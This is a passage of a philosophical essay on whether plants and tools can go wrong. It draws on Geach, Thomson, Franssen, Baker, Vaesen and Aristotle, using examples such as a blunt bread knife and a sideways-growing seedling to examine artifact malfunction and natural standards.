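# Can a plant grow wrongly or a tool cut wrongly? Error language and things that are not agents

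## What it takes to call something wrong

People use words for error about many things that are not trying to do anything. A gardener says that a plant is growing wrongly, a cook that a knife cuts badly, a doctor that a heart valve does not close as it should. Philosophers ask what such remarks mean, where the standard behind them comes from, and whether they are literally true or only a convenient way of talking about a thing as if it were a person. A standard is whatever determines what counts as going right or wrong for a given thing. An error, in the broad sense, is any departure from a standard, whether or not anyone is at fault. Claims about standards are normative, meaning that they concern how things should be, not how they are or usually are.

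Two simple cases show most of the difficulty. A bean seedling grows sideways along the ground while its neighbours grow upward, and a bread knife tears a fresh loaf into lumps. "It's growing wrongly" and "it's cutting wrongly" are ordinary remarks that nobody needs explained, even though neither the seedling nor the knife has any opinion about what it should do.

### Four things a speaker might mean

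Someone who says "it went wrong" of the seedling or the knife could mean that it surprised them. They could mean that it failed to serve a purpose, such as the gardener's wish for beans up a pole or the cook's wish for slices. They could also mean that it fell short of what a bean plant or a bread knife should be or do, or that it, or somebody behind it, is to blame.

In everyday mishaps, several of these conditions tend to hold at once, so people don't bother to separate them, but one can hold without another. A cook who has owned a blunt knife for years isn't surprised when it tears the loaf, but it is still a poor knife. A windowsill seedling that leans toward the glass ruins a tidy row but is perfectly healthy, since plants bend toward light. A grower of miniature trees may be delighted with a cramped, twisted pine that a forester would call a poor one. And a knife that has gone dull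 after ten years of normal use falls short of what a knife should do, though nobody did anything they shouldn't have.

Going wrong takes more than departing from what people expect or from what regularly happens. Surprise is the simplest reading of error, and so the most tempting, because it leaves no need to ask where standards come from. Fix explains in *The Error Condition* why this reading fails. If fruit fell faster than a proposed law of gravity allows, the law as formulated would be false. But if a driver keeps to the left on Route 66, American traffic law still stands, and the driver has gone wrong.

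In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. None of them concluded that Mercury was orbiting wrongly. Some searched for an unseen planet, and physicists eventually replaced the theory. Similarly, if a gardener objects to a sideways seedling only because she believes that all seedlings grow upward, the seedling refutes her belief, and she should drop it. To say that the seedling is growing wrongly, she needs a standard that no seedling's growth could refute.

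Fix makes the contrast a requirement on norms, holding that a principle is normative for a person's action only if the person can err with respect to it. The person must also be able to succeed, a requirement better known as "ought implies can". "Do A or don't do A" fails as a norm because nobody could break it, and "do A and don't do A" fails because nobody could follow it. Fix is discussing human action, but the same reasoning applies to objects. A test that every possible object passed would not be a standard for bread knives.

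A general statement can survive an exception without being a norm. "Most beans in this packet come up straight" stays true if one comes up crooked, but it only reports a frequency and doesn't imply that the crooked bean has gone wrong. What usually happens can also differ from the standard. If a factory turned out a year's supply of bread knives that all tear bread, tearing would be what those knives usually do, and every one of them would be a bad knife. The same holds for living things, if there is such a thing as a natural defect (a lack or flaw judged by how a thing's kind lives). Lott (2018) observes in *Foot's Grammar of Goodness* that "the Asian elephant has four legs" would remain true even if every living elephant had lost a leg to disease.

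### Bad as a what?

If someone who complains about the knife is not reporting surprise, we need another account of what they mean. *Good and Evil*, a short 1956 paper by the British philosopher Peter Geach, has shaped most later accounts. Geach sorts adjectives by a logical test. "This is a red book" splits into two claims, that this is a book and that this is red. He calls adjectives like "red" predicative. "This is a big flea" does not split in the same way. If it did, a big flea would be a big animal, since a flea is an animal. He calls "big" attributive because it has to be taken together with its noun.

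He argues that "good" and "bad" always behave like "big" and never like "red". Food supports life, but it does not follow that bad food does, just as what is true of banknotes may not be true of a forged one. For "good" he offers a test. If one person can see that a distant object is red, and a sharper-sighted but colour-blind friend can see that it is a car, they can pool what they know and learn that it is a red car. Two people could not learn that it was a good car in this way, with one supplying "good" and the other "car".

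So a thing can be bad only as a particular kind of thing, and when a speaker leaves out the noun, the context has to supply it. Some nouns, such as Geach's examples "thing" and "event", are too general to help. He illustrates this with the murder of Caesar. It was bad as something for a living creature to undergo, good as the end of a man who hoped that people would worship him as a god, and can be judged good or bad as a deed of the murderers. Asking whether it was a good or bad event, with nothing further understood, is meaningless. The "it" in "it went wrong" is just as general. The sideways seedling may be bad as a bean plant and as an ornament but good as rabbit food.

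One might worry that "good" then means something different each time, one thing for knives and another for stomachs. Geach answers with arithmetic. There is no single number by which one can multiply every number to get its square: 2 has to be doubled, 3 trebled. "Square of" is not ambiguous for all that, and once someone names a number its square is settled. In the same way, once someone names a kind of thing, what counts as a good one does not depend on anybody's taste. Somebody who has no idea what a hygrometer is for cannot say what a good one would be like, but Geach's view is that such a person does not fully know what "hygrometer" means either. (It is an instrument for measuring humidity.)

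Geach writes about adjectives, but the adverb "wrongly" depends just as much on the word it modifies, such as "growing" or "cutting". Fix gives the example of a person who answers 2 when given the numbers 36 and 18. The person has gone wrong if they were adding but not if they were dividing, so the answer alone is neither right nor wrong. Similarly, tearing is a fault in slicing but not in shredding pork with a fork, where the cook wants the meat to tear.

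### Kinds with a standard and kinds without

Only some kinds of thing come with a standard for judging their members. In *Normativity*, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson calls these "goodness-fixing kinds", meaning kinds for which there is such a property as being good as a member of that kind. Lenman (2018), in *Thomson on Goodness*, gives umbrellas, carving knives and lawnmowers as easy examples, and pebbles and smudges as examples of kinds that are not goodness-fixing. Some pebbles are good for skimming across a pond, but that is a standard for skimming stones, so a pebble that sinks at the first throw is not defective as a pebble.

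The idea identifies which kinds carry a standard but doesn't explain where the standard comes from. People make knives to cut things, so a knife's standard looks derived, meaning that the knife has it only because of what its makers, users or owners want from it. Standards for living things are harder to explain. Thomson counts guide dogs and beefsteak tomatoes as goodness-fixing kinds, and Lenman agrees, because both serve some human purpose. He is also fairly comfortable with parts of organisms, such as eyes and lungs. But Thomson includes tigers too, on the ground that a good tiger is a well-grown, physically fit one, and Lenman objects, asking whether a one-day-old tiger is well-grown. He suspects that tigers may be a good deal more like pebbles than like lawnmowers, and that people feel otherwise because they half imagine themselves as a zookeeper shopping for a healthy animal that will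 last. People have no such use for the smallpox virus, and Lenman sees no sense in praising a healthy one.

The remark about praise is the weaker part of his case. Geach had already pointed out that a person can call someone a good burglar without commending him, so the fact that nobody would praise a thriving virus does not show that no virus can be in good order. The zookeeper example is harder to answer, and it affects which plant to use as an example. A bean seedling is a crop, so when a gardener says that it is growing wrongly, the standard may be the gardener's own, as with the beefsteak tomato. A dandelion coming up sideways on waste ground would be a better test because it doesn't interfere with anyone's plans. If it too is growing wrongly, the standard must come from something other than what people want.

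Lenman cautions that a good specimen of a kind is not the same as a good member of it. A collector can pick out a good specimen of quartz, but there is no such thing as a good lump of quartz. By the same reasoning, a botanist can leave the crooked seedling out of a teaching collection because it does not show students what the species looks like, without saying that anything is wrong with it.

Some philosophers reject the larger claim that nothing is simply good. In *Simply Good*, Tucker (2017) defends the programme of G. E. Moore, whose *Principia Ethica* is the usual target here. He agrees with Thomson that the generic goodness she attacks is incoherent, but denies that Moore was mainly concerned with it. Lenman, too, rejects the larger claim, since he thinks a couple's happy marriage is a good thing and not merely good for the couple. But these objections concern the value of states of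 affairs, and even if the world is simply worse for containing a torn loaf, that doesn't explain what is wrong with the knife.

### Judging, directing and blaming

Someone who calls a knife bad is evaluating it. Thomson distinguishes judgments of this kind, such as that something is a good umbrella or that a person answered a question correctly, from what she calls directives, such as that Frances must move her rook. She also counts as a directive the judgment that a toaster should toast evenly. This is an odd case because a toaster, unlike Frances, can't take advice and act on it. The judgment seems to mean little more than that a toaster that burns one side of the bread is defective, in which case it is an evaluation phrased as a prescription.

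Blaming someone is different from judging that something is wrong or that someone ought to correct it. A pupil who copies a date from a misprinted textbook has given the wrong answer and ought to correct it, but is not at fault. With the bread knife, the three judgments apply to different things. The knife is bad, the cook should use another, and any blame belongs to whoever kept putting the knife in the dishwasher. It may be absurd to blame a knife, but that is not by itself a reason to doubt that it cuts badly.

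Some philosophers have wanted to tie evaluation more closely to prescription. Geach was arguing against a group at Oxford who held that the main function of "good" is to commend, so that "that is a good book" means something like "choose that book". He replies that someone who understood cricket but cared nothing for it could still say what makes a good batting wicket. Calling something a good A affects a choice only if the chooser happens to want an A. Human action is the exception, in his view, since nobody can avoid choosing how to act. He does not think the connection between calling things good and choosing them is accidental, however. People who want a knife will normally pick one they think good, and he considers this part of what wanting and choosing are. He thinks a people who regularly did the opposite could not be coherently described.

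Recent work on normativity distinguishes two kinds, under various names. *Defining Normativity* (Finlay 2017) calls them formal and robust. Something is formally normative if it provides a standard to compare other things against. The rules of chess qualify, as do the marking scheme for an exam and a shopping list, since the groceries either match the list or don't. Robust normativity gives somebody a genuine reason to act. Derek Parfit called the two kinds "rule-implying" and "reason-implying", David Copp calls them "generic" and "authoritative", and John Broome regards only the reason-giving kind as real normativity. Finlay objects to treating formal normativity as fake. When a teacher marks an answer wrong, the answer really does fail to match the scheme, and the teacher is not pretending that the pupil had some deep obligation to write a different one.

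Finlay proposes that both sorts of judgment concern the same kind of fact, and that one of them is robust because of the position of the person judging. He borrows Parfit's case of someone in a burning hotel who thinks "I ought to jump". The thought says only that jumping is necessary to survive, and it has force because the person wants to survive. Parfit would not have accepted this, since he held that reasons do not depend on what anyone wants, and the dispute continues. But Finlay's account fits the bread knife rather well. A cook with a loaf to slice and a curator writing a catalogue entry can agree in every detail that the knife cuts bread badly, but only the cook has a reason to reach for another. The philosopher of technology Maarten Franssen bases his analysis of malfunction on this link between defects and users' reasons.

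A standard that sorts seedlings into straight and crooked, or knives into good and bad, therefore requires only that they can meet it or fail to, whether or not they have reasons. This answers a common objection to calling plants and tools wrong, which is that a seedling can have no reason to grow upward and so cannot be failing to do as it should. The seedling can indeed have no such reason, but it can still fail to meet the standard.

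Anyone can invent a standard of this sort for anything. A man who needs forty-gram pebbles for a counterweight can divide a whole beach into correct and incorrect pebbles, but pebbles as a kind still have no standard of their own. If the knife is wrong only in the sense of formal normativity, it is wrong only in the way a pebble of the wrong weight is. Vaesen (2006), in *How Norms In Technology Ought To Be Interpreted*, defends normative statements about artifacts as a kind of normativity alongside the norms for engineers, against philosophers who hold that only human agents are subject to norms. Some of this disagreement may be verbal, since a knife has no normativity if the word means having reasons, but does if it means there is a standard to judge the knife by. In the second sense, each knife has indefinitely many standards, and someone has to explain why the one about slicing bread has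 a better claim than the rest.

Fix divides a thing's potentialities into capacities, whose exercises are activities of the thing, and vulnerabilities, whose manifestations merely happen to it. A person can walk well or badly but cannot explode well or badly. A capacity has its own standard, because exercising it incorrectly means failing at what it is a capacity to do. On this view, plants have capacities, since feeding themselves is something they do, but rocks and everything else that is not an organism have only vulnerabilities. The sideways seedling might then be failing at an activity of its own. The knife is never active in Fix's sense, so its standard would have to come from outside.

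That ordering fits poorly with how confident people are about the two cases. Hardly anyone doubts that a bread knife should cut bread, but Lenman is not sure there is any way a tiger should be. So it is an open question what sets the standard for each, and whether a thing has to know anything, or even do anything, to fall short of it.

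## Tools that cut wrongly and the purposes of makers and users

The standard for a bread knife seems to come from what its maker and user want. Both want it to slice bread, so when it tears the loaf, neither gets what they wanted. But makers and users don't always want the same thing, and we still need to explain how anyone's wants could make it true that something is wrong with a strip of steel.

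### Reasons for using a thing

In *The normativity of artefacts* (2006), Franssen offers an explanation based on what people have reason to do. He borrows a general account of normativity from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, in which a normative fact is about the difference other facts make to what somebody should do, believe or want. For example, it is an ordinary fact that a road is icy, and a normative fact that the ice gives drivers a reason to slow down.

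What could "this is a good drill" mean on such an account? It can't mean that everyone has a reason to use the drill, because most people at any given moment have nothing to drill. So Franssen builds the wish into the definition. Let K stand for a kind of tool and K-ing for what people use it to do, so that if K is "knife", K-ing is cutting. Slightly simplified, his two main definitions are these:

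- "x is a good K" means that x has certain features, and that these give anyone who wants the result of K-ing a reason to use x for it.
- "x is a malfunctioning K" means that x has certain features, and that these give a person a reason not to use x for K-ing.

Franssen uses a burnt-out iron to explain why the definition of malfunction leaves out what the person wants. A broken iron still makes a fine paperweight, and in one respect a better one than a working iron, since nobody will ever need it for ironing. The defect therefore gives everybody a reason only against using it as an iron, and once the definition includes that restriction, it does not have to mention anyone's wishes.

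The reason does not have to be decisive either. Jack plans to rob a bank and finds that his gun has jammed. He may still take it along, because waving it about will probably be enough. Jill wants to kill her boss, and her gun has jammed too, but even she might point it at him in the hope that he dies of fright. Only someone who definitely wants to fire a bullet has a conclusive reason to leave a jammed gun at home. One could reply that Jack and Jill are no longer using the gun for its function, but for something else it can do. That depends on how narrowly one describes a gun's function, and Franssen doubts that guns are only for firing bullets.

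As it stands, the definition of malfunction is too broad. A museum's eighteenth-century bread knife may slice perfectly well, but its age and rarity give the curator a reason not to cut bread with it, and nobody would say that it malfunctions. A cook also has a reason not to use a mediocre knife when a better one is at hand. Elsewhere in the paper, Franssen describes malfunction in its usual sense as a complete inability to do the job, and this narrower idea seems right. A tool malfunctions when its own condition leaves it unable to do what it is for. The malfunction then explains why people have reasons not to use the tool, rather than consisting in their having those reasons.

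### Skill, circumstances and the use plan

A good car gives an adult with shopping to do a reason to drive to the supermarket, but it gives a twelve-year-old no reason to drive to school. To deal with cases like this, Franssen borrows the idea of a use plan from Wybo Houkes, Pieter Vermaas and two colleagues. A use plan consists of the steps a user takes to get the intended result from a tool, together with the circumstances and skills those steps require. Much of the plan is usually left unstated, though some tools come with a thick manual. In the full definition, a good K gives a person a reason to use it if that person wants the result, knows the use plan, has the necessary abilities and is in suitable circumstances.

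The added conditions distinguish faults in a tool from many other reasons it may disappoint. A clinical thermometer is useless for checking an oven's temperature, an electric drill is useless where there is no power, and a ten-year-old would fell trees badly with a chainsaw, but nothing is wrong with the thermometer, the drill or the chainsaw. Franssen also finds it odd to say that a disposable lighter malfunctions when its gas runs out, since everyone understood from the start that it would.

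In *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, the American philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker (2009) includes similar conditions in her definition of malfunction. An artifact malfunctions when it fails to perform its intended function even though a competent operator is trying to use it in the conditions its designer had in mind. A car with an empty tank is not malfunctioning, and neither is a computer that does nothing for a two-year-old. Baker adds that the function has to be physically possible. People tried for centuries to build perpetual motion machines, and all the machines failed, but Baker would not say that any of them malfunctioned. Such a machine might work exactly as its builder planned, but the plan could never have achieved its purpose.

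Baker defines a malfunction as an event that requires somebody to be trying to use the thing. A blunt bread knife forgotten in a drawer isn't undergoing any such event, yet there is plainly something wrong with it. Ludger Jansen's distinction between having a malfunction and malfunctioning, which *Malfunctioning Artifacts* (Toyoshima and Jansen, 2025) takes up, helps here. A car whose ignition plug is soaked in fuel has a malfunction even while nobody wants to drive it, because it wouldn't start if somebody tried. It is malfunctioning only when somebody tries to start it and fails. Franssen's definition fits having a malfunction, and Baker's fits malfunctioning.

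### Why a stone can break but not malfunction

Campers without a hammer will look for a stone that "makes a good hammer". Franssen observes that if the stone cracks after a few blows, they won't readily say that their hammer is malfunctioning, although they would say something like that if the handle of a proper hammer snapped.

Franssen explains this with the example of a sugar cube, which cannot fly anybody from Amsterdam to Dublin. If being unable to do what aeroplanes do were enough to make something a malfunctioning aeroplane, the sugar cube would be one. So a malfunctioning K has to be a K already, and according to Franssen, what makes it a K is that somebody designed it as one. A broken drill and a sugar cube are equally useless for making holes, but only the drill was designed as a drill. Likewise, Franssen says that a screwdriver too thick to fit under the lid of a paint tin "does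 not make" a tin opener, so it can't be a tin opener that has broken down.

A tool's design history can apparently make it count as a tool of its kind even when it works very badly. Franssen once owned a pair of nail scissors so bad that they were practically useless, but they were still nail scissors. Many early jet engines exploded or collapsed within seconds of ignition, and engineers still called them jet engines. If nobody, including the inventor, can get a cork out with a strange new device, people will begin to doubt that it is a corkscrew. But if the inventor can show that this one came without an essential part, it is a malfunctioning corkscrew of a sound type. At some point the design history is no longer enough, as when somebody smashes a television set with a jackhammer. Baker thinks there is no sharp line between a broken hammer and something that isn't a hammer at all, and she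 regards this vagueness as a feature of the world and not only of the words.

Toyoshima and Jansen reject the restriction to designed things. On their account, a pebble that someone means to use as a paperweight malfunctions if it fails to hold down a sheet of paper in a very strong gust of wind. They don't have to say that Franssen's sugar cube is a malfunctioning aeroplane, because they require that the object already had the relevant capacity before anyone found a use for it. A pebble can hold down paper, but a sugar cube has never been able to fly, so Franssen's example doesn't refute them.

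Their example is not a good one, however, because a shop-bought paperweight of the same weight would have failed in the same gust, and nobody would have returned it. A stone that splits along a hidden flaw would be a better example, since the problem is in the stone. Even that stone differs from the hammer, because the camper's purpose sets the standard by which some stones do the job better than others, and that standard stops applying once the camper throws the stone away and picks up a new one. The discarded stone is then just a stone in two pieces, whereas a hammer with a snapped handle is still broken even if nobody has a nail to drive.

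Design may not be the only source of this kind of permanence in a standard. If a family has used the same stone to hold the kitchen door open for three generations and the stone crumbles, "the doorstop's broken" sounds quite natural. Toyoshima and Jansen leave open whether their account extends to such conventional uses. In a later paper, *The Goodness and Kindhood of Artefacts*, Franssen takes design to settle a tool's function and sets aside the controversy about use. Franssen compares a nutcracker and a rock that are both good for cracking a certain nut. This makes the nutcracker a good nutcracker, but it doesn't make the rock a good rock, just as skimming well doesn't make a pebble a good pebble.

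### One torn loaf

Suppose a cook tries to slice a loaf with a knife and ends up with lumps. Quite different things may have gone wrong.

*The knife is blunt.* It was sharp when it left the shop and has had ten years of use. The fault is in the knife. It can no longer do what its maker made it to do, which is also what the cook wants, so the maker's and the user's standards agree. It is a poor knife if it still gets through a loaf with some effort and a malfunctioning one if it can only tear the bread, though there is no exact point at which one becomes the other. Either judgement applies only to this knife, and others of the same model may be excellent.

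*The factory made a mistake.* The grinding machine missed this blade, so it came out of the box about as blunt as the old one. The physical fault is much the same, but this knife also departs from the maker's drawings, and the buyer has grounds for complaint. Faulty materials belong in this category too. Baker mentions a university library whose bricks were held up by mortar with too much sand in it.

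*The design is bad.* Every knife of this model has teeth so coarse that they rip the crumb. The cook's copy matches the drawings exactly, but it falls short of what the designer meant it to do and of what anyone may expect of something sold as a bread knife. Baker counts faulty design among the sources of malfunction. Franssen allows that a whole type can be poor compared with other types, but doubts that a whole type can malfunction, because if no copy worked, it would be hard to see how anyone could sell it as a knife. The coarse-toothed knives still cut some sort of slice, so "poor" is probably the better word for them.

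A knife for slitting open the pages of uncut books has to be fairly blunt. If a cook uses one on bread and it tears the loaf, the cook picked the wrong knife, but nothing is the matter with the knife. The mistake was in the choice, and the standard is the ordinary one for choosing means to an end. "That's a bad knife for bread" is true, but it is no criticism of the knife as a book knife. Franssen gives a similar example about saws. People who cut gypsum blocks for interior walls are advised to use a worn or cheap saw, since gypsum would ruin a good one, so a poor saw is a good choice for this job. Someone rich enough to buy a new saw every day would see it differently, which shows how far these judgments depend on the user's own reasons.

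*The cook holds it clumsily.* Pressing a bread knife straight down squashes a loaf that gentle sawing would have sliced. The error is the cook's, and the use plan supplies the standard. The case is less clear if the cook is left-handed and the maker has ground the teeth on one side only, so that the blade veers off in the left hand. Franssen would say that her atypical abilities explain why she disagrees with other people about whether the knife is good. The cook might answer that the maker designed the use plan only for right-handed people. She and the maker can both be right, since the knife meets the maker's standard but not hers.

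A sound knife in skilled hands will make a mess of a frozen loaf. Cutting frozen bread is outside the knife's use plan, so the attempt was a mistake if the cook knew the bread was frozen, and bad luck if not. But if the box said "cuts frozen food", the knife would fall short of a standard that its maker took on by printing those words.

That last variation shows a difference between designed and improvised tools. Franssen remarks that someone who sits on a cardboard box and goes through it has only himself to blame, because it was his own idea that the box would hold him. A maker who sells a chair has in effect promised that it will hold people who sit on it normally, and owes it to them to have good grounds for thinking so.

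### When makers and users want different things

Franssen's definitions assess a tool by what it is for. Vaesen (2011) later objected, in *The functional bias of the dual nature of technical artefacts program*, that people ask far more of their tools than that. In the 1920s a Dr Geyser developed the Tricho System, which removed unwanted hair with X-rays. Clients took a four-minute dose to the face, often once a week for several months. The device did what it was for, but it was a terrible thing to use because it also caused radiation dermatitis and skin cancer. The American authorities banned it in the 1940s.

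Franssen can partly answer this, since his definition implies only *a* reason to use the tool, which the risk of cancer easily outweighs. But it would be strange to call the Tricho System a good hair remover and say nothing more. The better conclusion is that malfunction is only one way for a tool to be bad, since the device was dangerous without malfunctioning.

Some of Vaesen's other cases concern standards that matter only to the manufacturer. In 1986 the British firm W&T Avery replaced its 1983 shop scale, the Avery 1770, with the A600, which did the same job. The A600 had fewer parts, and workers could put them all in from above, which saved the firm time, storage and floor space. Joseph Whitworth's British standard for screws, set in 1841, gave the thread an angle of 55 degrees. William Sellers's simpler version of 1864 had an angle of 60 degrees and a flattened tip. It spread across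 the United States because it was easier to make, not because it held things together any better. A manufacturer who calls a screw good may mean only that it conforms to the current version of such a standard.

A maker's purpose can differ from a user's, and then it matters whose purpose counts. Suppose a firm uses soft steel in its bread knives so that they go blunt within a year and customers have to buy another. By the firm's private standard, a knife that stayed sharp for a decade would be a failure. De Ridder (2006) mentions a roughly similar real case in a footnote to *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*. He notes that manufacturers apparently design light bulbs to stop working after a certain number of hours, and that one might conclude that wearing out is part of a light bulb's function. He sets the question aside as a quibble about words.

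Houkes and Vermaas's theory of functions, which De Ridder relies on, suggests an answer. Under this theory, a person may justifiably treat one of a tool's capacities as its function only if they believe that the tool has the capacity and that the use plan succeeds partly because of it. They must also have grounds for both beliefs, which can be as simple as having read the label. Finally, the people who developed the plan must have chosen the tool for that capacity and told others about the plan. In the soft steel case, the firm told its customers about slicing bread but not about the replacement sales. By the last condition, slicing is therefore the function, and going blunt early is a defect even though it benefits the firm.

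Houkes and Vermaas's first version of the theory had an awkward consequence for broken things. If I discover that a practical joker has taken the microphone out of my telephone, I no longer believe that the telephone can carry my voice, so I could no longer say that carrying my voice is its function. De Ridder repairs this by requiring only that the person believe the tool has the capacity *or should have it*. This seems to put "should" into the account that was meant to explain it. His defence is that the "should" rests on what the designers told people about the tool, or on what it could have done if nothing had interfered. The telephone's standard is still a derived one in the repaired theory.

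In a separate article, *Produced to Use*, Houkes and Vermaas (2009) go further and argue that functions cannot be the basis for saying what artifacts are. They characterise artifacts instead by their place in use plans. For the bread knife, judging it by the use plan will nearly always give the same result as judging it by its function, because the plan is to use the knife to slice bread.

### Does the norm belong to the knife?

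People say that a knife cuts badly, and also that it *ought* to cut better. Franssen holds that the "ought" claim, taken at face value, is a category mistake, because what someone ought to do depends on how their reasons balance out, and a knife has no reasons. He proposes that when people say a tool ought to do something, they mean that they are justified in expecting it to. The justification can be evidence, such as the testing that went into the design, or a right the buyer has because a maker, shop or repairer made a promise.

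Vaesen, whose earlier defence of norms for artifacts appeared in the same year as Franssen's paper, offers three cases that are problems for translations of this kind. In the first, someone who lets go of a pen may say that it ought to fall. If it hung in the air they would be astonished, but they wouldn't call it a bad pen, as they would if it left no ink on the paper. In the second, a car's owner has left the lights on overnight, and they now glow only dimly. She says that the car ought to start, but she fully expects that it won't. The third case is an old car. It is a poor means of transport, but its designer did everything a designer could, since nobody has ever built a car that doesn't wear out.

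Of the three cases, the old car is the strongest. The pen is evidence against the idea that "ought" only ever reports a prediction, but Franssen never said that it did, and a buyer's right to a working pen justifies expecting it to have ink. The car with dim lights may not have anything wrong with it, because a flat battery is a lot like an empty lighter. With the old car, nobody has good evidence that it will start, and the guarantee ran out long ago, so neither of Franssen's justifications applies, yet it is still a car that doesn't go. His definition of malfunction easily handles this case, since the owner has every reason not to rely on the car for transport, but his translation of "ought" into justified expectation fails. It seems simpler to read "a car ought to start" as meaning that a car that doesn't start is to that extent a bad car, as with the earlier remark about Thomson's toaster.

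Vaesen's own account draws on the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguishes several stances people can take to predict what a thing will do. People taking the physical stance predict from the laws of nature and what the thing is made of. Those taking the design stance ignore all that, assume that somebody built the thing for a purpose it can serve, and predict accordingly. Vaesen gives the example of a machine for adding numbers, and argues that if it is to count as an adder, it ought to produce eleven when given seven and four.

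Read strictly, this would rule out bad adders, because a machine that produced twelve would not count as an adder. Vaesen words it better in his conclusion, where he holds that the machine ought to produce eleven or else fail to be a *well-functioning* adder. But then something other than its output must make it an adder, and the obvious candidate is again that somebody built it to add. The design stance describes well how people use a standard once they have one. When the answer comes out as twelve, they keep their view of what the machine is for and find fault with the machine. But the design stance doesn't explain where the standard came from. Vaesen admits that his arguments may not be decisive, and thinks that norms for artifacts are worth keeping because they make sense of engineering, whether or not they turn out to be genuinely normative.

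This disagreement is mostly over the verbal question, raised earlier, of what to call normative. Vaesen complains that Dancy's theory leaves no room for norms that apply to artifacts, because on that theory "a knife ought to be sharp" is normative only if it favours some further action, such as an engineer's making sharper knives. Franssen starts from the same theory but takes the further action to be the cook's reaching for another knife. Radder (2009), in *Why Technologies Are Inherently Normative*, likewise holds that technologies are normative through and through, but defines a norm as a directive about what people should say or do. All of them can agree that a particular knife is blunt, that its maker meant it to slice bread and that it can't.

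Baker disputes the view that malfunction exists only in the way people talk. A physicist might hold this view because a broken machine obeys the laws of nature just as a working one does, and Baker finds the same attitude in much recent metaphysics. Baker's test case is the space shuttle *Columbia*, which broke up on its return to Earth in 2003 after a wing was damaged at launch. For Peter van Inwagen, there are strictly speaking no space shuttles, only tiny things arranged like one. For David Lewis, as Baker applies his views, a shuttle exists but is only the sum of its particles. On either view, some particles changed their arrangement that day but no object ceased to exist. Baker replies that particles make up a shuttle without being identical to it, so an object did cease to exist when *Columbia* broke up.

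Baker also argues that depending on minds does not make a thing unreal. Nobody could be in debt or hold a driving licence in a world without beliefs and intentions, but that doesn't make debts imaginary. Sorting things by whether they depend on minds puts carburettors in the same class as after-images, and Baker takes this as a sign that it is the wrong way to sort them. This part of her case is convincing, and it doesn't need the claim about the extra object. Someone who thinks that a knife is nothing over and above its atoms can still say that somebody arranged those atoms to slice bread and that they are no longer in a shape to do it. Her argument supports taking "the knife is malfunctioning" as literally true, but Baker says she has no theory of normativity, and she doesn't explain what kind of standard is involved.

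Peter Kroes argued that an explanation of how a tool works must include the standard, because it connects the tool's physical structure with its function, which is normative. De Ridder disagrees. In Kroes's own example, Newcomen's steam engine, cold water condenses steam in a cylinder, atmospheric pressure pushes the piston down, a beam tips and a pump moves. This shows that the engine can drive a pump, but not that driving pumps is what it is for. Similarly, the physics of an electric guitar shows that it can be used to play tunes or smash loudspeakers, but not which of these it is for. Establishing what the engine is for requires a theory of functions, which takes designers and users into account. De Ridder concludes that the normative question can be left to that theory, so the explanation of the mechanism need not be normative.

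This seems right for the bread knife. We can explain how sharp teeth bite into a crust, and equally well how rounded teeth drag at the crumb until it tears. Only someone who already knows that the knife is for slicing can tell which of these explains a fault. De Ridder does allow that explanations of broken things use some normative language, because a repairer has to know how the parts were supposed to fit and move before she can find out what is wrong.

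Unlike everyone discussed so far, Crawford Elder does not trace the knife's standard back to somebody's intentions. Houkes and Vermaas (2009) report in *Artefacts in Analytic Metaphysics* that he puts household screwdrivers together with biological items in a class of "copied kinds", whose members share a shape, a function and a set of normal circumstances. On his account, a new screwdriver gets its function from a history of use and copying that began long before its maker set to work. This plausibly describes a craftsman who makes bread knives as his teacher did and never asks why the edge has teeth. The account has more difficulty with Franssen's newly invented corkscrew, which could have a part missing even though it was not copied from anything.

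## Plants that grow wrongly and the standards of their kind

Unlike a bread knife or a corkscrew, a plant may have a standard that doesn't depend on what anyone wants from it. That standard can conflict with the gardener's, as the examples of a pear and a grape show.

### A trained pear and a seedless grape

Gardeners who want a pear tree to grow flat against a wall tie its young branches sideways along wires and cut back whatever grows in other directions. The tree usually responds by sending up strong vertical shoots from the horizontal branches. These spoil the pattern, shade the fruit and bear little themselves, so the gardener complains that the tree is growing wrongly and cuts the shoots out. Judged as a pear tree, though, it is growing well. Pears left alone grow tall, and one would expect a healthy tied-down tree to send up vigorous upright growth.

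If the gardener sells the house to someone who wants an ordinary tree, the upright shoots stop being wrong, although the tree has not changed. Fire blight, a bacterial disease that blackens pear shoots and can kill the tree, is equally bad for the pear under either owner.

Seedless grapes show the opposite conflict, in which a trait that makes the vine a good crop looks like a defect in a grapevine. In many table varieties, the seeds begin to form but stop growing while they are still small and soft. Growers want this, and would be disappointed by a vine that suddenly produced hard pips. But the vine can't reproduce by seed the way wild grapevines do, so growers have to multiply it from cuttings.

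In the *Physics*, Aristotle reports an example from an earlier thinker, Antiphon, that fits the pear well. If somebody planted a wooden bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, wood would come up, not a bed. Antiphon took this to show that a thing's real nature is its material. Aristotle disagrees, because people give birth to people, and a human being passes on a form, not just flesh. But he accepts the contrast between the bed and the wood. Natural things have a source of change and rest within themselves, and a bed, considered as a bed, has none. The flat pear is like a bed made of living wood, and if the new owner leaves it alone long enough, it will grow into an ordinary pear tree.

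### Aristotle on mistakes in nature

In the eighth chapter of Book II, Aristotle argues from human crafts to the conclusion that nature can make mistakes. His argument runs roughly as follows:

- Crafts aim at ends. When a grammarian writes correctly or a doctor measures out the right dose, the result serves a purpose.
- People practising a craft sometimes miss the end. The grammarian makes a slip, or the doctor pours out the wrong dose. The attempt still had a purpose, but it did not achieve it.
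- Natural things also develop for the sake of ends.
- So natural development can miss its end too, and "monstrosities", meaning badly malformed offspring, are failures of this sort.

The controversial premise is that natural things develop for the sake of ends, and Aristotle knows that some people deny it. They point out that rain doesn't fall to make the corn grow, any more than it falls to spoil a crop on the threshing floor. Vapour rises, cools and falls as water, and the corn happens to benefit. They suggest that front teeth may come up sharp and back teeth broad in the same way, without being for anything. Empedocles had suggested that creatures whose parts happened to suit them survived, while the others, such as his man-faced oxen, died out.

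Aristotle replies that teeth come up in the same way always or nearly always, whereas coincidences are rare. He takes it as agreed that such things are either coincidences or for an end, and concludes that teeth are for an end. This leaves out things that happen regularly but for no purpose. He himself says that nobody thinks frequent rain in winter is a coincidence, so by the same reasoning winter rain would have to fall for the sake of something, which his opponents found hard to believe.

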